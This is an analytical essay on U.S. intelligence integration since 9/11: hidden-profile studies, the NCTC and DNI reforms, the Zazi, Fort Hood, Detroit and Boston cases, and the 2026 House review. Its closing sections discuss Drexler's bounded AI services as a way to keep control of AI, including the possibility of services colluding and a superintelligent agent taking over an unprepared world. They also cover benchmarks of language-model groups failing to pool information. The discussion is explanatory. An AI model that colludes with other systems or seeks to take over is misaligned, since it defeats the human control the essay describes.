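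Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups mentioned more of the information that everybody had than of the information that only one member had, by two standard deviations, which is a very large difference for this kind of research. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Groups that brought out more of the facts held by only one member made better decisions. Members pooled information equally well face to face and through computers, which suggests that a better communication system may not be enough.

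### From students to agencies

The experiments made pooling easy in several ways, since the students could talk to one another, had no secrets to protect, and knew they had to reach a decision together. The agencies had none of these advantages, so the results suggest that removing the wall and the turf wars would not have been enough to make officials pool what they knew. The closest real case is the New York meeting of June 11, 2001, where the discussion stayed on the photographs everyone could see and "Dave", the CIA analyst, did not mention Mihdhar's visa or Hazmi's flight. He blamed the CIA's rules for his silence, and it is unclear from the experiments whether he would have spoken up without them.

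In other ways the student experiments are a poor guide to intelligence agencies. Stasser and Titus arranged the facts so that each member's share pointed to the wrong answer, and agencies seldom face such a neat arrangement. Each of Dave's facts pointed the right way on its own. The Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui case are closer to a hidden profile, because each looked weak alone. Students also spend a short time on a choice that hardly affects them, while intelligence officers have months, files and a duty to get it right. For these reasons, the figure of eight times should not be applied to the CIA.

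Professionals show the same tendency, though. James Larson and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing Groups*, gave two invented cases to hospital teams made up of a resident, an intern and a medical student, who had each watched a different version of a video interview with the patient. The teams discussed shared information earlier and more often than information only one member had. But as the discussion went on, the resident, who led the team, repeated more and more of the unshared information and so kept it from being lost, a role nobody had at the June 11 meeting.

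Some changes to the task helped the students. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), Stasser and Dennis Stewart gave groups a murder mystery. Groups that were sure the clues were sufficient to identify the murderer found him more often than groups that thought they might have to rely on judgment. *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (1995), which the two wrote with Gwen Wittenbaum, found that groups brought out more unshared facts when everyone knew which member had extra information about which suspect. Although nobody could have promised the analysts in the summer of 2001 that the clues were sufficient, somebody could have told the agents in New York that Dave had read the CIA's cables on Kuala Lumpur.

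## What 25 years of reform changed

At the June 2001 meeting in New York, nobody had the job of combining what the CIA and the FBI knew. Congress tried to create that job in 2004. Since then, there have been enough attempted and foiled attacks to give some idea of which steps in combining intelligence a law can fix.

### What Congress gave and what it withheld

President Bush set up the NCTC by executive order in August 2004, about a month after the 9/11 Commission reported. The new center absorbed the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, which the government had created a year earlier to merge reports of terrorist threats. That December Congress wrote the NCTC into the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act and placed it under a new Director of National Intelligence.

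Under the act, the NCTC's staff, who come from many agencies, analyze and integrate the government's intelligence on terrorism, whichever agency collected it. They also plan counterterrorism work across the government and can assign roles and responsibilities to other agencies. An NCTC analyst is supposed to see what the CIA knows about a suspect abroad and what the FBI knows about him at home, and to compare the two.

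Congress limited the NCTC's authority. The House Intelligence Committee points out that the center "may not direct the execution of counterterrorism operations" and that it never took on the full operational role the 9/11 Commission had envisioned. The Commission had not wanted the center to command anyone either, but it had expected the center's plans to determine who would do what. Because the center cannot give agencies orders, it has little power to make them follow its plans.

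Congress also left intelligence that concerns only domestic terrorists to the FBI. After the abuses of the Hoover years, there was a good case for keeping the NCTC, a center full of foreign intelligence officers, away from purely American suspects. But the line is hard to draw when an American plots alone after watching foreign propaganda. Bruce Hoffman argued in his May 20, 2026 testimony to the committee, *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, that the distinction between foreign and domestic terrorism has dissolved. He cited data showing that right-wing extremists now commit most terrorist killings in the United States. He wanted Congress to let the NCTC analyze domestic threats, with strong safeguards for civil liberties.

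The DNI took over two of the old DCI's three jobs, managing the intelligence community and advising the president, while a separate director ran the CIA. The Commission thought any chief executive needs three powers, but the DNI clearly received only one of them, the power to set common standards. The DNI draws up the national intelligence budget but can move only limited sums between agencies without their consent. The DNI also has a say in choosing most agency heads but cannot dismiss them. Congress also protected the legal authority of the department heads, including the secretary of defense.

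In one respect the DNI was weaker than the DCI had been. In January 2000 Tenet could have ordered his own officers to put Mihdhar on the watchlist, whereas a DNI would have had to go through the CIA's director. In 2011 the Commission's two chairmen complained that the DNI was still not the driving force for integration they had envisioned, and called the position's power over budgets and personnel "lamentably ambiguous".

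### Three cases in the fall of 2009

Between September and December 2009, three plots inside the United States tested the new arrangements.

In early September, NSA analysts were monitoring an e-mail address in Pakistan that an al Qaeda courier used. Someone in the United States e-mailed the address, urgently asking for the quantities for an explosive mixture. The NSA told the FBI, whose agents traced the message to Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver in Denver. He had trained with al Qaeda in Pakistan and planned, with two friends from New York, to carry out suicide bombings on the city's subway. Agents followed him to New York, where he gave up the plan. They arrested him in Colorado on September 19.

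The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded in its 2014 report on Section 702 of FISA that the subway plot might have succeeded without the tip. Section 702, enacted in 2008, is the provision under which the NSA had read the courier's email. The board was willing to criticize the NSA, and had condemned another of the agency's programs as unlawful earlier that year.

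In 1999 the NSA did not share its intercepts about Hazmi. In 2009 its analysts passed a message from foreign to domestic intelligence within days, and the FBI assigned a large team to it. Asking, telling, permission and ownership all worked. Recognizing the threat was easy because the message showed a man asking an al Qaeda courier about explosives. The case fits Dahl's finding that precise information stops plots more often than pieced-together fragments do.

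The Zazi case also showed that sharing intelligence can do harm. New York police detectives showed Zazi's photograph to an imam who had helped them before, and the imam warned Zazi that the police were asking about him. The FBI lost its chance to watch Zazi without his knowledge.

On November 5, 2009, Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot 13 people dead and wounded more than 30 at Fort Hood in Texas. He had been writing to Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born extremist preacher in Yemen. The FBI had read the messages, though the House Intelligence Committee said not every agency had access to this information, and Senator Susan Collins asked whether unnecessary restrictions on sharing were to blame. William Webster, a former FBI director who led an outside review of the case, reported in 2012 that the Bureau's San Diego office had sent two of the messages to Washington in January 2009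 and asked colleagues there to look into Hasan.

The request went to a joint terrorism task force, an FBI-led team of staff from several agencies. A supervisor took about seven weeks to assign it to an investigator from the Defense Department. The investigator had 90 days and did the work on the last one. He read Hasan's Army evaluations, which praised his research on Islam, and decided against an interview. The San Diego agents thought this answer was inadequate but did not raise their doubts with anyone senior. A Senate committee later found that an instructor and a colleague at Hasan's Army hospital had each called him a "ticking time bomb", but nobody from the FBI had spoken to either of them.

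Fort Hood was therefore mostly a failure of ownership, and it closely resembles the search for Mihdhar in August 2001. In both cases one office saw a reason to worry and sent a request to another, but had no way to make the other office treat it as urgent. One man on the task force worked for both the Defense Department and the FBI, which removed the barrier between them. But he used his access to read the Army's paperwork rather than to talk to Hasan's colleagues, who could have told him something useful.

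On Christmas Day 2009, a Nigerian passenger, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear as his flight from Amsterdam approached Detroit. The device failed to detonate properly, and other passengers overpowered him. Five weeks earlier, his father had told American embassy staff in Nigeria that he feared his son was involved with extremists in Yemen. The intelligence agencies also had reports that al Qaeda's branch in Yemen was working with a Nigerian. Officials entered the son's name in the central database of suspected terrorists, but nobody added it to the no-fly list, which would have kept him off the plane.

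This case is the clearest test of the 2004 law, because analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC could see the information. The White House review, which the House Intelligence Committee quotes, found that "the dots were never connected" and that a lack of sharing did not seem to be the main problem. Watchlisting staff at both places had not searched all the databases open to them. Some searches on the man's name were incomplete or faulty, and one finished report went out late. No law or rule stood in the way, and Congress had created the NCTC to make such connections, but the analysts still did not see that the worried father's son might be the Nigerian in the reports.

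The reports were harder to connect before the attempted bombing on Christmas Day 2009 than they seemed afterward. But checking on a named man whose own father had reported him was much easier than guessing at a plot from scattered themes. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2010 review of the attempt found that no single agency had seen itself as responsible for tracking and identifying every terrorist threat. Congress had given the NCTC the leading role in analysis, but the CIA kept its own counterterrorism analysts, and each group could assume that the other was following up on the scattered reports.

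### Boston

In March 2011 Russian intelligence warned the FBI that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an immigrant of Chechen descent living near Boston, had become an extremist and planned to travel to Russia to join armed groups there. An agent on the Boston joint terrorism task force interviewed Tsarnaev and his parents, found no link to terrorism and closed the inquiry that June. The FBI asked the Russians for more information and received none.

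In January 2012 Tsarnaev flew to Russia, as the warning had predicted. Customs computers sent an alert about the trip to an officer on the agent's task force. Four inspectors general who investigated the case together in 2014 found no record that the officer told the agent. Tsarnaev returned to the United States that July. On April 15, 2013, he and his younger brother set off two bombs at the Boston Marathon that killed three people and injured more than 260.

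The inspectors general concluded that the agencies had generally shared information and followed their procedures, but that Tsarnaev's trip deserved more investigation. The procedures may have been part of the problem. Once the agent closed his inquiry, nobody was responsible for Tsarnaev, so the alert reached a task force where no one was waiting for it. No one had been waiting for the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles in March 2000 either.

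Boston's police commissioner, Edward Davis, testified that nobody had told his department about the Russian warning before the bombing, although he had officers on the task force. He added that he could not say his own detectives would have reached a different conclusion from the FBI's. That was fair, since there was little to find in 2011. The best chance came the next year, when Tsarnaev traveled to Russia, as the warning had said he would.

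### Attacks that did not happen

Fort Hood, Detroit and Boston are well known because they went wrong. The House Intelligence Committee argues that most successes go unreported because agencies must protect sources and methods and journalists pay more attention to failures. An official who prevents an attack may also never learn of it. If a border inspector had turned Mihdhar away in January 2000, the government would have recorded only a refused traveler. Consular officers now refuse hundreds of visa applications a year on security grounds, and nobody knows how many of those people would have done harm.

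The absence of another attack like September 11 is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because such attacks are rare. It is still the evidence usually given, and Hoffman called it "a towering achievement" at the House hearing. If an attack on that scale had a 4 percent chance of happening in any year without reform, the country would still have had a 36 percent chance of going 25 years without one. If the yearly chance had been 10 percent, that figure would be only 7 percent, which would suggest that something made the country safer. But that could have been the war against al Qaeda in Afghanistan or stronger cockpit doors, with little help from better analysis. The committee lists luck, vigilant citizens and foreign police among the reasons plots fail, and the first two saved the flight to Detroit.

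Counts of people stopped at the border are also unreliable. The committee reports that officers on the land borders used to encounter hundreds of foreigners on the terrorist watchlist and recently encountered thousands. It attributes most of the increase to the government's 2025 decision to classify drug cartels as terrorist organizations.

Zazi's case is better evidence because the public record shows who learned what, when they learned it, and whom they told. It supports the modest claim that in 2009 the agencies could quickly and lawfully pass a clear warning from foreign intelligence to domestic investigators, which they often could not do in 2001.

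### The price of sharing

Wider access also gave more people the chance to leak. After September 11, the State Department put many of its diplomatic cables into a database on a Defense Department network so that officials elsewhere in the government could search them. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied some 250,000 of the cables, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports, and gave them to the website WikiLeaks. The State Department then disconnected its database from the network.

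In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting secret documents, many about the war in Ukraine, in an online chat group. The Air Force's inspector general found that Teixeira's unit had been giving its technicians weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered, which made it unclear who needed to know what. Some of his supervisors had also caught him looking at intelligence he had no reason to read, but had not fully reported it.

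The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can read a report. Suppose one reader in a million leaks each year. A report open to 50 people then has a 0.005 percent chance of leaking in a year, while a report open to 500,000 has a 39 percent chance. These figures are made up, but they suggest that officials should distinguish between sending a report to the people who need it and opening it to everyone with a clearance. The failures of 2000 called for the first kind of sharing. Mihdhar's visa information had to reach the watchlist staff and a few FBI agents, and showing it to half a million other people would not have helped.

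Leaks also undo sharing that was working. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that leaks, and the failure to hold leakers accountable, had "contributed greatly" to new barriers by giving agencies a reason to restrict access. An official who remembers the Manning leaks will be more reluctant to release reports.

Some of the reforms reduced the privacy of people who are not suspected of anything. In 2012, partly in response to Fort Hood and Detroit, the DNI and the attorney general issued new guidelines that let NCTC staff keep other agencies' databases, including information about Americans with no known link to terrorism, for up to five years instead of 180 days. The committee still considers it an open question whether the government has struck the right balance between the center's needs and Americans' privacy.

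Sharing more information can add little of use. State and local governments run "fusion centers", where police and federal staff exchange reports of possible threats. A Senate subcommittee reviewed 13 months of the centers' reporting and said in 2012 that it could not identify any report that had uncovered a terrorist threat. Some of the reports described lawful activity. Later studies may have reached more favorable conclusions, but the finding is a reason to ask what a new sharing program has caught before expanding it.

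Section 702 has a better record. The committee says that the program's intelligence contributes to more than 60 percent of the articles in the president's daily briefing. It also says that FBI staff broke the program's rules often enough to worry both parties. Congress tightened the rules in 2024 but let the program's legal authority expire in April 2026. The surveillance continues because the FISA court has recertified it until mid-March 2027.

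### The House review of 2026

The House Intelligence Committee published its bipartisan review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations on August 31, 2026. It judged that the reforms Congress adopted had largely succeeded in their main purpose, preventing another attack on that scale. It found the NCTC effective despite "some hiccups" and said it should remain separate from other agencies. The committee also praised the decision to create a DNI and said the case for one was as strong as ever.

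These verdicts rest on interviews, briefings and the testimony of expert witnesses. The published review gives no count of the plots the NCTC helped stop, and the committee was judging agencies it has overseen since they were created. The review's criticisms are more specific than its praise and deserve more weight.

The committee had three concerns about the DNI. Directors have managed the agencies inconsistently, the office has grown far beyond the several hundred people the Commission had in mind, and the DNI is often not the president's main intelligence adviser, although the law assigns the DNI that role. Presidents rely on the people they trust, and some have preferred the CIA's director. The committee found tension between the two officials in nearly every administration.

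It found that information sharing had improved greatly since 2001 and that there was no "unbreachable" wall between intelligence and law enforcement. But some problems resemble those in the Mihdhar case. Small pieces of operational reporting still fall below the threshold for a formal report and stay inside the agency that collected them. Agencies have recently published more analysis that only their own leaders can see. Some have responded to disputes over jurisdiction by creating special restrictions on the information they collect.

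The committee's most worrying finding is that the country's position on counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies and stopping their operations, is "eerily similar" to its position on terrorism before September 11. The agencies measure success by investigations and prosecutions more than by the operations they disrupt, as the FBI once did with terrorism. No agency has to share what it learns with the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates the work. When the House Intelligence Committee released the review, it said that the lessons of counterterrorism had not carried over to other fields. So the reforms seem to have improved counterterrorism more than they changed how the agencies work in general. Hammond's argument that every boundary separates something would lead us to expect this, since a center for terrorism brings terrorism reports together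 and leaves other reports where they were.

The review lists eight vulnerabilities and makes 20 recommendations. Those that bear on integration fall fairly neatly under its four steps.

| Step | What the committee found | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and telling | Useful fragments stay inside agencies, and state and local police receive too little | Computer systems that work across agencies; closer work with local police; a possible duty to share counterintelligence |
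| Permission | Officials classify too much, and staff at other departments often lack clearances | A review of how agencies classify information, with more of it released in unclassified form |
| Recognition | Analysts need deeper expertise, and agencies make too little use of public information | Training in open-source analysis; a reserve of former officers; studies of why analysts were right as well as wrong |
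| Ownership | Officers work for their agency more than for a shared mission | Teams from several agencies as the normal way of working; promotion that rewards joint service; the NCTC as lead integrator on terrorism |

The proposal to study correct judgments addresses Dahl's complaint that researchers learn only from disasters. The committee wants each agency to ask whether there was evidence against its view, and whether the same reports would have supported the same conclusion about another country.

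Other recommendations are discouragingly old. Half of Zegart's twelve studies had already called for officers to serve in other agencies. The committee also says the DNI needs greater control over the agencies' budgets and calls this a significant step toward real integration, but none of its 20 recommendations proposes it. The committee may have expected the defense committees to object, since the Pentagon's budget pays for much of the intelligence community, and similar objections limited the CIA in 1947.

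The committee also wants the government to finish a system that takes fingerprints or photographs of foreign visitors when they arrive and when they leave. Congress has been passing laws for such a system since 1996. Officials now record the names of nearly everyone who leaves by air, but biometric checks on departures were still incomplete at the last full count. Departure records would have helped in August 2001, when two FBI analysts wrongly assumed that Hazmi had left the country.

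### Shrinking the coordinator

Many of the committee's recommendations are instructions to the ODNI, which was shrinking as the members wrote. In August 2025 the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, announced ODNI 2.0, a plan to remove "redundant missions, functions and personnel". CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* puts the planned reduction at about 700 of 2,000 staff. Gabbard closed or reduced several centers that combined intelligence on particular subjects, including cyberattacks, foreign influence operations and weapons proliferation.

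Gabbard resigned in June 2026. President Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, acting director and told him to shrink the office further. Within days Pulte had fired six people and sent 45 others back to the agencies that had lent them. Lillis, Cohen and Holmes (2026) reported in *Trump's acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees* that the NCTC had lost nobody, though many had expected it to be a main target. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* that the cuts did affect coordination and that a senior official went on leave.

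People other than Trump's allies have also argued for a smaller office. At the House hearing in May, Jamil Jaffer, who runs a national security institute at George Mason University, said the ODNI should be a "tiger team", small and focused on budgets and integration. Hoffman agreed that it had grown much larger than anyone intended. John Pistole, a former deputy director of the FBI, said it had probably "outgrown its usefulness" at its current size. In WXXI News' *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, Steven Cash, a former CIA officer who now leads a group critical of Trump, recalled the original joke about the job, that the DNI would get only a deputy, a table with 18 chairs and an excellent coffee machine.

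Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a related argument that many of the borrowed staff should return to their own agencies. Each analyst moved to a coordinating office leaves one fewer producing the material it coordinates, and another layer of review can slow a report without improving it.

Cash nevertheless thought that the cuts had gone much too far, and said of the progress since 2001, "All the gains, I think, are gone." Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, accepted that there was room for responsible reductions. But they warned Pulte that large cuts on top of those of 2025 could endanger the mission of an office created to prevent another September 11. *Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, described the work of the cyber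 center on Gabbard's list, which held monthly classified briefings for companies that run power, water and communications systems, and had bought commercial threat data for the whole government under a single contract. The article's figure for the staff reduction, more than 40 percent, is higher than CBS's numbers imply.

Even if the coordinating office should be small, these may not have been the right cuts. Jaffer and Cotton's arguments would justify removing people who duplicate the agencies' analysis. The borrowed staff are different because they know what their home agencies have and whom to call there. This kind of knowledge helped groups in the murder mystery experiments. The Republican-majority House committee noted that questions had arisen about whether the reductions cut into the office's integration work as well as its bloat.

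### The CIA and the council

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within the ODNI, writes assessments that combine the views of all 18 intelligence agencies. Reuters reported on November 3, 2026 that the CIA had stopped co-authoring these assessments in 2025 (Banco and Landay, *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*). The council had relied heavily on CIA analysts for subjects such as Iran and Russia. Five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran.

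The break came during what officials called one of the biggest turf wars in three decades. Gabbard's office had revoked the security clearances of current and former intelligence officials, and the White House chief of staff had to step in several times to calm the two sides. Gabbard's office also stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress for a few days after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. In 2025 her office also stopped briefing Congress on threats to elections.

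Both agencies dispute parts of this. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the council's work, and an ODNI official said the number of assessments was close to its historical trend. Reuters' sources were mostly anonymous, and some had lost their jobs under Trump. But the denials don't fully rebut the claim. CIA analysts could still share intelligence with the council while putting their own judgments in separate papers, as the sources described, and a normal number of assessments would not show whether the CIA had helped write them.

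Separate papers can reduce the herding that Garicano and Posner warned about, since a CIA team that writes alone cannot simply adopt the council's view. But a president may receive two papers without being told where they disagree or why. Morgan Muir, a former deputy DNI, compared the result to a pond of lily pads on which everybody can pick their own pad to listen to.

Analysts' fear may do more damage than the dispute between the agencies. Two former officials and a current one said that some analysts, expecting retaliation, now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views. Reforming databases and clearances doesn't help when analysts choose not to write down their judgments.

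Hoffman drew a related lesson from August 2001, telling the committee that even the best intelligence is of little use if political leaders are unwilling or unable to act on it. He overstated his example by counting all of that year's briefing items on bin Laden or al Qaeda as warnings of an attack at home. But the events of 2025 and 2026 support his argument about leaders, because they show how much integration depends on them.

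The CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments without any change to the 2004 law. Jay Clayton became DNI in August 2026 and resumed the election briefings to Congress. In a later version of their article, Banco and Landay quoted an intelligence official who said the CIA had begun to co-author some of the assessments again.

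## What a defense built from bounded AI services leaves to institutions

The CIA and the ODNI stopped writing some assessments together without any change in the law, so a defense that relies on agencies to integrate intelligence can fail whenever their leaders quarrel. A defense built from AI services is attractive because the services have no leaders. How much of the agencies' work it would take over depends partly on what Drexler proposed in 2019 and partly on what readers have inferred from his proposal.

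### Services in place of agents

Translation is Drexler's standard example of a service. A translation program might translate better if its developers also trained it on history, psychology and chemistry, but they would still be training it only to translate well and cheaply. Drexler sees no reason why wide knowledge would give it plans of its own, and he thinks the same holds for many harder tasks, including designing aircraft.

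He argues that services could match agents because people want AI for particular tasks, none of which requires every ability at once. When people want something new, they need a new service, and AI services can increasingly do the work of developing one, such as designing, training and testing systems. A collection that includes "the service of developing new services" could therefore come to do whatever a general agent could do, at a superhuman level. An agent with the same range would need all the same functions, but they would be hidden inside one system that might have goals of its own.

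Separate services would also give engineers more ways to keep control. Engineers could limit what each service reads, test the parts before using them, and have independent systems criticize one another's plans. Drexler thinks systems with different training and opposed tasks are unlikely to collude.

He does not claim that services are inherently safe. People could use them to do harm or to build dangerous agents, and several connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

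### A defense that somebody has to run

Drexler expects that someone will eventually build general agents unless others prevent it, and that some of these agents may have goals that conflict with people's. He proposes preparing for them with services that are already superhuman. Some services would design attacks while others designed defenses, and defenders would deploy the defenses that held up, using far more resources than any attacker would likely have. Other services would watch for dangerous physical capabilities and stop anyone from using them. He reasons that an agent can dominate the world only if nobody else has comparable abilities, so even a superintelligent agent could not take over a world that had prepared.

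The attack designs would also suggest what the surveillance should look for. Warning analysts developed a similar method after Pearl Harbor. The CTC knew that method in 2001 but did not apply it to hijacked aircraft.

Drexler calls his account a sketch and sets aside questions of "human perceptions, preferences, objectives, opportunities, and actions". Those questions would include who chooses which attacks to study, who reads the surveillance results and who can order a response.

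The idea that government agencies would combine the results of all these services is an inference from Drexler's proposal. It rests on his statements that the services would be separate systems with separate tasks and that people would keep control of strategic decisions. If so, somebody has to bring the separate results to the people who decide, and agencies already have the legal powers to collect intelligence and use force. But Drexler also writes that some services would coordinate others and that a full set would include a single "seamless interface" to all of them, so he evidently expects machines to do much of the combining. The inference is strongest for work that requires legal authority, such as opening another agency's files or ordering its staff to act.

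### Institutions as a model

Drexler discusses institutions more in his later writing. In an essay on what he calls "open agencies", he describes how to use AI for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. Several models propose plans, and others criticize them. Specialized agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while independent monitors report what happens. One large model could fill any of these roles. Drexler also concedes that making catastrophic goals impossible to achieve "may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve".

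His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes further and treats institutions as the way to keep powerful AI under control. He argues that authority, delegation, accountability and review keep human projects on course without anybody controlling the participants' thoughts. Such projects have sent spacecraft to the Moon, even though nobody understands the whole of a spacecraft.

The Moon mission is a favorable example because it has a single goal and a manager with authority over the parts, which the 9/11 Commission found missing in every case it reviewed. In 2001, the FBI and the CIA each had authority, delegation, accountability and review internally, but Mihdhar was not stopped because his case crossed from one agency to the other. Drexler's model explains how an organization could safely direct AI systems on a project it is responsible for, but it is less helpful for a threat that no one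 is responsible for yet.

He has also suggested that AI may make some organizations unnecessary. In *The Bypass Principle*, from January 2025, he predicts that AI will often go around obstacles that people think it must overcome. If a manufacturer is too rigid to change, its customers can switch to a new competitor that uses AI throughout, because they care only about what they receive. This works best when an organization's dealings with the outside world are simple.

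New firms cannot easily replace an intelligence agency. A new firm might write better analysis than the FBI, but it could not apply for a FISA warrant or arrest anybody, and its staff could not get around originator control without leaking secrets. Zegart's evidence also suggests that government agencies seldom close, however badly they adapt. Drexler acknowledges at the end of his essay that obstacles "have also blocked folly".

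### The four steps

Services could contribute to every step of integration, but more to some steps than others. The division in the table is an inference from the events of 2000 and 2001.

| Step | What a bounded service could supply | What stays with people | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking and telling | Reading every report; running searches continuously; telling two offices that they have asked about the same man | Deciding what to search for, and opening their files to the search | In 2000 the NSA searched for "Khaled" until May, but apparently not for "Nawaf" |
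| Permission | Finding the rule that applies; drafting a request and sending it to the right office; releasing only the records that match | Writing the rules, granting exceptions and answering for leaks | In June 2001 "Jane" held back the NSA's reports from the Cole agents |
| Recognition | Proposing attacks, listing indicators and checking every report against them | Choosing which attacks to worry about, and judging what a match means | In August 2001 "Robin" printed the Phoenix memo while looking for something else |
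| Ownership | Tracking each lead, recording who received it and flagging any that nobody has answered | Assigning the case, giving orders to other offices and taking responsibility | In August 2001 the search for Mihdhar went to New York as "Routine" |

Bounded AI services would help most with requesting and sharing information. Dozens of people read cables about the hijackers' travel in early 2000, and each judged them by the needs of their own job. A service with the standing task of reporting any suspect who held a US visa or flew to an American city would have picked out those cables regardless of workload.

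Cheaper sharing would also change officers' incentives. If a service cut the cost of clearing and sending a report from $50 to 50 cents, the officer in the earlier example would share it. But only her superiors could remove her fear of a reprimand.

Drexler's *Framework* lists tools for handling permission under the heading "structured transparency". They include automatic redaction, filters on what a user may ask, time limits on access and a requirement that several parties approve a request. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes a similar tool, a secure AI system that people could trust with information too sensitive to show one another. In January 2000 the CIA could have given such a system its list of suspects and the State Department its visa records. The system would have returned only Mihdhar's visa, to a few named officers, and neither agency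 would have read the other's files. This would avoid the main risk of opening a database to half a million people. But the system would hold both sets of secrets, so spies would want to break into it, and the agencies would have to agree on who ran it.

Services might also have made the misreading of the wall worse. Drexler suggests training models to predict what people would approve of, and using them to guide other services. If the FBI had trained such a model in 2001 on decisions made at headquarters, it would probably have predicted that the Cole agent would not be allowed to join the search for Mihdhar, because nearly everybody there believed the wall forbade it. A service that compared the request with the written procedures might have caught the mistake. But somebody at the Bureau would still have had to trust the text over years of practice, at a time when staff were afraid of the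 FISA court.

Recognition is hard to hand over to AI services because proposing scenarios was not the main difficulty. The FAA's analysts listed a suicide hijacking in 1999 but judged it unlikely. A service could propose thousands of attacks with indicators for each, but every indicator officials watched would add false matches for analysts to check. Officials would still have to choose which few to watch, and they could choose wrongly.

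A service that recorded deliveries would help with ownership. It could have shown within minutes that nobody had sent the FBI Mihdhar's visa documents, contrary to the CIA's cable of January 2000.

### The search for Nawaf

The NSA database search that nobody ran shows how these pieces depend on one another. Suppose a service had compared each new intercept with everything the NSA already had on file. When the three first names arrived in late 1999, before the men met in Kuala Lumpur, it would have found the earlier intercepts connected with the same facility and returned Nawaf al Hazmi's full name and his friendship with Khalid.

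Someone first had to order the search and decide how far it should go. A service that read only finished reports would have missed the earlier intercepts, which the NSA had never reported.

Under the restriction the NSA had just placed on its bin Laden reports, the name could have gone to the CIA and the FBI's intelligence staff, but criminal investigators would have needed permission to see it. Those investigators included the New York agents who had come across the facility in the embassy bombings case and were the people most likely to understand the result.

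The next search would have had to cover the State Department's visa files. Suppose, for illustration, that these held 20,000 visas from one consulate, and that one applicant in 500 had the surname al Hazmi and one in 200 had the first name Nawaf. The surname alone would match about 40 people, but the full name would match only 0.2 people by chance on average (20,000 ÷ 500 ÷ 200), so a match would probably be the right man.

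That would have given the CIA two suspects with US visas instead of one. But its officers had not watchlisted Mihdhar, whose visa they already knew about, and the same office might not have acted on a better result either.

The agencies could have changed this by agreeing on a default in advance. For example, a service could have sent the name of any al Qaeda suspect with a US visa straight to the watchlist staff and the FBI, unless a CIA officer stopped it and recorded a reason. The name would then have gone out even if an overworked officer did nothing, whereas in 2000 doing nothing kept it back. The CIA might have had good reasons to stop some names, such as protecting a foreign partner or following a suspect without alarming him. The 1998 directive already required the CIA to send names promptly, so the default would have needed no new policy, but it would have needed a senior official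 who could make both agencies accept it.

### Groups of language models

Designers of such a defense could also have several AI systems discuss their findings and reach a joint conclusion. Researchers have tested whether groups of language models do this better than people, using the hidden-profile tasks that Stasser and Titus devised for students.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks drawn from earlier studies of people, scenarios written for the purpose, and problems generated automatically. As in the student experiments, the models in a group share some facts, each has a clue that the others lack, and the group can find the right answer only if the models pool what they know.

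A single model first receives all the facts, which shows that the problem is solvable. If a group then fails with the same facts divided among its members, the fault is in the discussion, not in the individual models' reasoning ability. *Consilience* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, reports that groups of models reproduce many of the failures that psychologists found in people, and that adding models or rounds of discussion does not guarantee a better answer.

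These failures occurred even though the tests included no career worries, secrecy rules or rivalry between agencies. Connecting several services and letting them exchange messages is therefore not a reliable way to integrate their findings. *Consilience* proposes a controller that decides at each point in the discussion whether to ask for missing evidence, clarify a disagreement, challenge an unsupported claim or stop. The residents who led the hospital teams did part of this job.

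An easier remedy for AI models is often to give one model all the facts. A person cannot read every agency's files, but a model can read far more of them, and the benchmark's comparison depends on a single model that has everything. Engineers who divide information among models for convenience can stop doing so. An intelligence agency may not have that choice, because the law or the owner of a report may forbid putting the facts in one place. If the CIA, the FBI and the NSA each ran a model on their own files and let the models communicate, they would recreate the benchmark's conditions.

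Each task in the tests is guaranteed to have a right answer that the combined clues are enough to reach, which is not true of intelligence work. Students did better at a murder mystery when they were sure the clues were sufficient, but an analyst following threat reports can never be sure of that. The benchmark may therefore make pooling look easier than it would be for agencies. On the other hand, the clues in both the benchmark and the student experiments mislead more systematically than real clues usually do.

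### What agencies already do

Intelligence agencies have used AI mainly to help analysts read faster. By 2024, according to the Associated Press, thousands of analysts across the 18 U.S. agencies were using Osiris, a tool the CIA developed. It summarized public and commercially available material, cited its sources and answered follow-up questions. Osiris covered only part of all-source analysis and left out the intercepts and agents' reports that were at issue in 2000.

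The agencies have also brought language models into their secret networks. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had installed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for them on a network cut off from the internet. The model could read the files a user gave it but did not learn from them, so one person's secrets could not turn up in another's answers. This protects the need-to-know rule, but it also means that the model itself will not connect the questions of two analysts asking about the same man, which was the connection officials needed in 2000.

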